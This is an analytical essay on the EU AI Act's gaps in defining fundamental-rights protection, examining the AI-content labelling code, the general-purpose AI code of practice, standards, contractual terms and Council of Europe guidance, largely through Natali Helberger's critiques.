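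They supported this with studies on the side effects of labels. Readers who see "AI-generated" on a headline tend to assume that no human was involved, and become more sceptical. Labels on deepfakes can make people less willing to share good-quality genuine news. On the other hand, a label on AI-made political satire helped viewers to understand the joke and enjoy it more. More detail is not always better: in one experiment, a disclosure of two sentences produced the most trust and one of five sentences produced less. (Lower trust is not necessarily a failure, if the content deserves less.)

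A month later, *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025) proposed that signatories distinguish "fully AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" content. The second category included AI summaries of human writing and photographs from which AI had removed an object. In their comments on the draft, Miotto and Helberger welcomed the distinction but thought the label still worked mainly as a warning. They suggested a "quality label" that would also show what the publisher had done to make the content trustworthy.

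The distinction did not remain a general requirement. In March 2026, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) said in the *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that they had made everything that went beyond the Act voluntary. In the same month, Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026) repeated in *Understanding AI transparency* that a generic label hides the difference between a lightly edited text and one that a model wrote from a short prompt. They concluded that such a label can fail even to tell people how AI was involved.

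The final code, published in June 2026, met their requests unevenly:

| Request | Final code |
|---|---|
| Labels that distinguish degrees of AI use | Encouraged for visual labels; required "where appropriate" for audio |
| User tests of the icons | Carried out in several member states |
| A quality label showing safeguards | Not included |
| Academics among those who can report missing labels | Included, but signatories are only encouraged to offer a reporting channel |
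| AI information that survives editing and reposting | Providers must try to preserve metadata; platforms are encouraged to |
| Rights for readers to filter AI-written news or flag bias | Not included |
| Disclosure of AI text under editorial control | Still exempt |

The code comes with free icons for "AI generated" and "AI modified" content, plus a basic one with only the letters "AI". The law firm Philip Lee's example of modified content is an authentic photograph with a face swapped in, and its example of generated content is an entirely synthetic video of a politician. In the user tests, icons with explanatory text were significantly more noticeable and clear. A publisher can still comply with the basic icon, so the drafters' evidence supports Helberger's request more than their binding rules do.

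These results do not show how much influence she and her co-authors had, because hundreds of people and organisations took part. The drafters also had no power to grant some requests, since a voluntary code cannot create new rights for readers or remove an exemption written into the Act.

But the drafters could have made the exemption more demanding. Media companies already subject to editorial standards may rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need a policy for human review or editorial control and a named person or organisation with editorial responsibility, but they do not have to record the review of individual texts. If one of them publishes an unlabelled AI article and claims that somebody checked it, an authority may find it hard to prove otherwise.

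## Codes of practice, standards and contracts

The transparency code leaves most decisions about human review to the publisher. The Act similarly leaves open the larger question of when an AI system puts fundamental rights at risk. It sets out who has to assess risks, keep records and report problems, but not how much protection is enough. Helberger calls this a "substantive vacuum" in her expert opinion.

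Suppose a chatbot that answers questions about an election mentions the large parties far more often than the small ones. Its provider might see this as a fair reflection of news coverage, or as a threat to voters' access to diverse political information. If it sees a threat, it also has to decide how balanced the answers should be. The Act has no benchmark for either decision, and the provider is the first to make both. Helberger points out that courts and specialised agencies have usually done this work of interpreting rights in context and balancing them against each other. Smuha (2025), a legal scholar at KU Leuven, also finds that many of the Act's main provisions delegate critical regulatory tasks to AI providers.

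National parliaments can do little about this. By Helberger's account, member states cannot adopt stricter rules on matters that the Act already regulates.

### Who could fill the vacuum

The Act gives several bodies a part in interpreting it:

- European standards bodies write the technical standards that companies can follow.
- The AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states, helps to develop common criteria and benchmarks.
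- A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office to systemic risks.
- The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency has a permanent seat on an advisory forum.
- National authorities that protect fundamental rights can demand documentation and ask for technical tests.
- The Commission can issue its own specifications if the standards do too little for fundamental rights.

Helberger objects that all these rules are procedural too. They cover who may give advice or raise an alarm, but not what should count as a violation. She also finds it curious that the Act gives no role to courts, particularly the European Court of Human Rights, or to the Council of Europe, the 46-state human rights organisation that the court belongs to.

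The EU's Court of Justice still has a role, because it can interpret the Act like any other EU law and review the Commission's fines on model providers. Bouché, Helberger and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs as media technology* that the Court of Justice often refers to the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. But a provider has to assess its model before releasing it, and a court rules only after someone has brought a case.

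### Why Helberger doubts the standards bodies

EU product law usually sets "essential requirements" and leaves the details to technical standards, as *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains. A law might require toys to be safe for small children, for example, and a standard would then specify how large the parts must be. The AI Act uses the same method. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that a European standards body has written at the Commission's request, benefits from a presumption that it complies with the law. (Helberger cites Article 43 for this, but the rule is in Article 40.)

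The size of a toy's parts is easy to measure, but Helberger asks whether harm to human rights can be measured technically at all. She warns against simplifying rights to make them easy for companies to comply with. She also repeats a common criticism of the standards bodies, that they are close to industry, have little expertise in fundamental rights and are not democratically accountable. Under the Act, participants in standard-setting are to aim for a balanced representation of interests, but an invitation to take part is of limited use to small civil society groups that cannot afford to send anyone to years of technical meetings.

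Some of the work suits engineers. A standard can specify how to test whether a system makes more errors for one ethnic group than another, or which records to keep. A technical committee would find it much harder to justify the point at which a difference in error rates becomes unacceptable, which is what worries Helberger.

She explored where this could lead in *FutureNewsCorp, or how the AI Act changed the future of news* (2024), published online in 2023 while the Act was still a draft. The article is a "legal fiction scenario" about the largest news company in Europe in 2043. Helberger uses the story to argue that the Act could shift the power to define responsible AI use from editors and regulators to technology developers and standards bodies. She argues that this could change the structure and workings of the whole news sector.

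Today, an editor decides how much space a minor party gets on a newspaper's homepage. If a standards committee defined diversity as a score, and a software company designed its news recommender to reach that score, they would make much of that decision for the editor.

A scenario can show that such a shift is possible, but not how likely it is. The final Act also makes this route less direct, because it classifies few media uses outside elections as high-risk, so the standards for high-risk systems will not apply to most newsroom tools. But developers can gain the same power without standards. For example, a newspaper that licenses a finished writing assistant accepts the developer's choices about which subjects the assistant refuses to discuss.

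### What a code of practice does

The Act has three kinds of document that are easy to confuse:

| | Harmonised standard (Article 40) | Code of practice (Articles 50 and 56) | Code of conduct (Article 95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | European standards bodies | Independent experts, in a process run by the AI Office | Companies or their associations |
| What it covers | High-risk systems and general-purpose models | General-purpose models; separately, labelling | Systems that are not high-risk |
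| Legal effect | Presumption that the provider complies | Helps to show compliance, without a presumption | None; it extends rules to companies that have no such duty |

Most AI in the media belongs in the last column. Helberger notes that codes of conduct should also deal with diversity in design, AI literacy and harm to vulnerable people, all of which are relevant to journalism. But publishers are not legally required to follow these codes.

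A code of practice has more force because it is backed by binding duties. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 117* reproduces the Act's description of these codes as a "central tool" for compliance, at least until a suitable harmonised standard exists. Signing is voluntary in a limited sense, because under Article 53(4) a model provider that refuses must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) points out that the code gives no presumption of conformity, so signing does not guarantee compliance.

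### The protest over the draft code

The code for general-purpose models is a good test of Helberger's concern because its drafters had to decide which risks companies must assess. The third draft, from March 2025, listed some risks that every provider of a model with systemic risk would have to consider and others that were optional. Discrimination and privacy were optional, according to *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique by the digital rights organisation CDT. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter, objected that the draft also listed child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images as optional.

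Eight of the politicians who had negotiated the Act also protested. They included Brando Benifei, who had led the negotiations for Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states. The eight wrote to the Commission that they had never intended to make the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary, and that a code could not change what legislators had agreed. They accused the drafters of confusing how a provider is placed in the upper tier, which depends partly on its model's capabilities, with what it must then assess. They argued that a provider in that tier should have to assess all the risks named in the Act, including those to fundamental rights.

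According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code*, the drafters reasoned that a developer cannot know all the later uses of its model, and that the companies that build products on it should therefore be responsible for rights.

The drafters were right that the Act's definition of systemic risk requires a link to high-impact capabilities, which the negotiators played down in their letter. But the definition also names fundamental rights, so it gives no basis for treating them as optional. The drafters' argument about later uses also fails for faults in the model itself, such as political bias, because companies that build on the model cannot fix them.

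### What the final code requires

The Commission received the final code on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts had written it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Only its safety and security chapter deals with systemic risk, and the chairs who led the drafting assumed that 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. The text, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to assess four risks in every case:

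- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

For everything else, the provider works through a process:

1. It lists possible risks of every kind named in the Act's definition, including risks to fundamental rights. It must draw on the code's examples, which include freedom of expression, discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and the concentration of power.
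2. It decides which of these are systemic under that definition, which includes the link to high-impact capabilities.
3. It tests the model for each systemic risk and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria that it has set and justified itself.

This is better than the March draft, because a signatory can no longer leave fundamental rights out of its initial list. Benifei said the negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. But a signatory can still drop a risk to rights at the second step.

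In their 2026 study for the Council of Europe, Helberger and colleagues mention chatbots that favour a small selection of political parties. If nobody designed such a chatbot to influence voters, its bias is probably not the "strategic distortion" that the code means by harmful manipulation. The provider would therefore have to list the bias as a possible risk to democratic processes. It could then argue that much weaker models have the same bias, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, and assess it no further.

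If the provider treated the bias as systemic, it would still choose its own standard at the fourth step. It must define measurable levels of risk for the four fixed risks, but for others it may use different "appropriate" criteria if such levels are unsuitable. The provider has to report its assessment to the AI Office, which can object. However, neither the Act nor the code defines how much political bias is too much, so a substantive vacuum remains, though it is smaller than in the draft.

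Helberger does not appear to have commented publicly on the final code. Bouché and colleagues describe how codes of practice work and mention that model providers help draft them, but do not evaluate the result.

### Rules made by contract

Helberger argues in the expert opinion that much of the regulation will happen through terms of use, which one company writes and the other accepts. Codes and standards, by contrast, go through a public process. Her argument continues the 2023 warning about private ordering, and she adds two examples that matter to the media.

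Some providers of general-purpose AI reserve the right to change or stop a service without warning. If a newspaper has built an archive chatbot on such a service, the chatbot could suddenly answer differently or not at all. The Act entitles the newspaper to documentation about the model, but not to continued access to it. Helberger compares this with the media's experience of social media platforms, where publishers that relied on Facebook for readers suffered when the company changed its news feed.

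Other terms discourage or forbid scraping (collecting a system's output automatically) and reverse engineering (trying to work out how the system functions). A journalist who wants to know whether a chatbot treats political parties differently may have to ask it thousands of questions automatically, and could lose access for doing so. Companies have legitimate reasons for these clauses, such as preventing competitors from copying their models, so an exception for journalism and research would make more sense than banning the clauses.

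Helberger wants systematic checks on whether terms of use are fair. The Act's closest provision lets the AI Office recommend model contract terms, but these are voluntary and meant for high-risk systems and their suppliers. Her opinion deliberately leaves out competition law, consumer law and the EU's platform laws, so she has shown a gap in the AI Act but not necessarily in EU law as a whole.

Helberger also sees responsible procurement as a way to create demand for AI that respects rights, which could put pressure on providers. The Council of Europe published guidelines in 2023 to help media organisations procure AI responsibly. A large broadcaster may be able to negotiate terms, but even a very good checklist mostly helps a local newspaper decide whether to accept the provider's terms or do without the product.

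### Research access

Scientists face the same contractual barriers as journalists. In March 2024, more than 100 AI researchers in the United States complained in an open letter that companies' terms had no exemption for good-faith research, so researchers could lose their accounts for testing a model. Helberger considers the lack of a research exemption one of the Act's main gaps, since the law relies on researchers to help develop and assess AI systems.

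The general-purpose AI code partly fills this gap. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safety restrictions. They must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, for example by suing them, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

These protections are useful but narrower than a right of access. The provider sets the selection criteria and can refuse access to a model that counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. Access is also meant for assessing systemic risks, so a university team studying how chatbots summarise local news would probably not qualify if the provider had already decided that errors in local news are not a systemic risk.

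### The argument over delay

Because nobody has settled what adequate protection means, companies can argue against applying the Act. They can say that they cannot know whether they comply, and that it is unfair to fine them for guessing wrong. Large companies can pay lawyers to reduce the uncertainty, but a start-up may postpone its product or launch it elsewhere.

The timetable gave them further reason to complain. Under *Article 56*, the code for general-purpose models should have been ready by 2 May 2025. It arrived more than two months late, 23 days before the duties began. Poland had already called for a "stop-the-clock" pause on parts of the Act. In the Irish Times commentary *US pressure has complicated efforts to regulate AI* (2025), a member of the European Parliament links such calls to American pressure and to fears that the EU was moving too fast.

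Groups other than technology companies also complain about complexity. News Media Europe, an association representing more than 2,700 news brands, asks in its *Digital Fitness check* (2026) for EU digital rules to be simplified well beyond the Commission's proposals, though that is not the same as asking for delay. The chairs of the code's safety chapter worried about the AI Office's capacity and wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also warned that the computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, and wanted a better one.

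Helberger, van Dijck and de Vreese (2025), in *Europe wrote the AI rulebook. Can it deliver on its ambitions?*, accept less bureaucracy but reject both weaker protection and a pause. They argue that Europe can only improve its rules by applying them. They also dispute that regulation holds back the European AI industry, for three reasons:

- Doctors, farmers, journalists and other professional users can find reliable AI more easily.
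- Investors face less legal risk.
- Consumers worry less about the technology.

The article is a short opinion piece and gives no data for these effects. The first two also depend on rules clear enough to follow. A newspaper cannot rely on a provider's promise to protect freedom of expression if the provider decides what that protection means, and an investor gains little certainty from a duty with no clear definition. Helberger's criticism of the Act therefore weakens her economic case for applying it quickly.

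Helberger's position is more convincing for general-purpose models than for high-risk systems. Model providers had a code, though it came late, and they had a year before the Commission could fine them. Providers of high-risk systems were still waiting for standards when the EU postponed their duties in 2026. But a delay helps only if somebody uses the time to decide what the duties mean, and additional technical standards would not resolve her questions about fundamental rights.

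Helberger and her co-authors also see a political danger in giving way to the companies asking for the pause. Europeans depend on these companies, which use that position to challenge laws that elected legislators have passed. Helberger and her co-authors would therefore not be satisfied with replacing American cloud giants with European ones. They want a "Continental AI Democracy Action plan" to strengthen regulators, journalists, researchers and citizens, and they want institutions to be free to decide against using AI.

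### Guidance from the Council of Europe

In their 2026 study, Helberger and colleagues recommend that the Council of Europe develop guidance on when generative AI threatens human rights and democracy, and which uses are unacceptable. The main purpose of its Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that binds the states that join it, is to protect these values. The AI Act grew out of product law and must balance those values against the internal market and innovation, which in their view makes it more vulnerable to economic pressure.

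They use freedom of expression to show what such guidance could look like. The European Court of Human Rights protects speech that shocks or offends, but allows states to act against speech that promotes hatred based on intolerance. This suggests that a chatbot provider should not treat every polarising political text as a risk to remove, because excessive filtering can also harm freedom of expression. A Council of Europe guidance note from December 2025 already discusses the effects on free expression separately for underlying models, filtering tools and finished products such as chatbots.

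Case law will not settle everything, because the court mostly judges what states have done in individual cases, while the harm from a language model may build up over millions of answers. Helberger and colleagues note that a single discriminatory answer may seem too minor to matter, even though the same bias repeated at scale affects people's opportunities. They want risk assessments to cover this cumulative harm but do not propose a way to measure it.

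Helberger and colleagues also think that preventing harm is not enough. States have a duty to create good conditions for free expression, and the researchers suggest this could include funding, tax incentives or a broader mandate for public broadcasters to develop AI in the public interest. They accept that media freedom includes the choice of technology, but suggest that news publishers should consider how their deals with companies such as OpenAI affect the wider information system. A legal duty to do so could threaten media freedom, so this seems better suited to professional ethics. The idea of "public interest innovation" also needs more work, and the researchers say there is little guidance on what the term means.

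Helberger pointed out in 2024 that the Convention's commitments are as abstract as the Act's, and that much depends on how willing each state is to implement them. Guidance from the Council of Europe would not bind OpenAI or Google directly either. But signatories of the general-purpose AI code must take account of relevant information from initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for identifying risks. If the AI Office endorsed the Council of Europe's guidance, those companies would have to consider it when they draw up their lists of risks, without the EU having to amend the Act.
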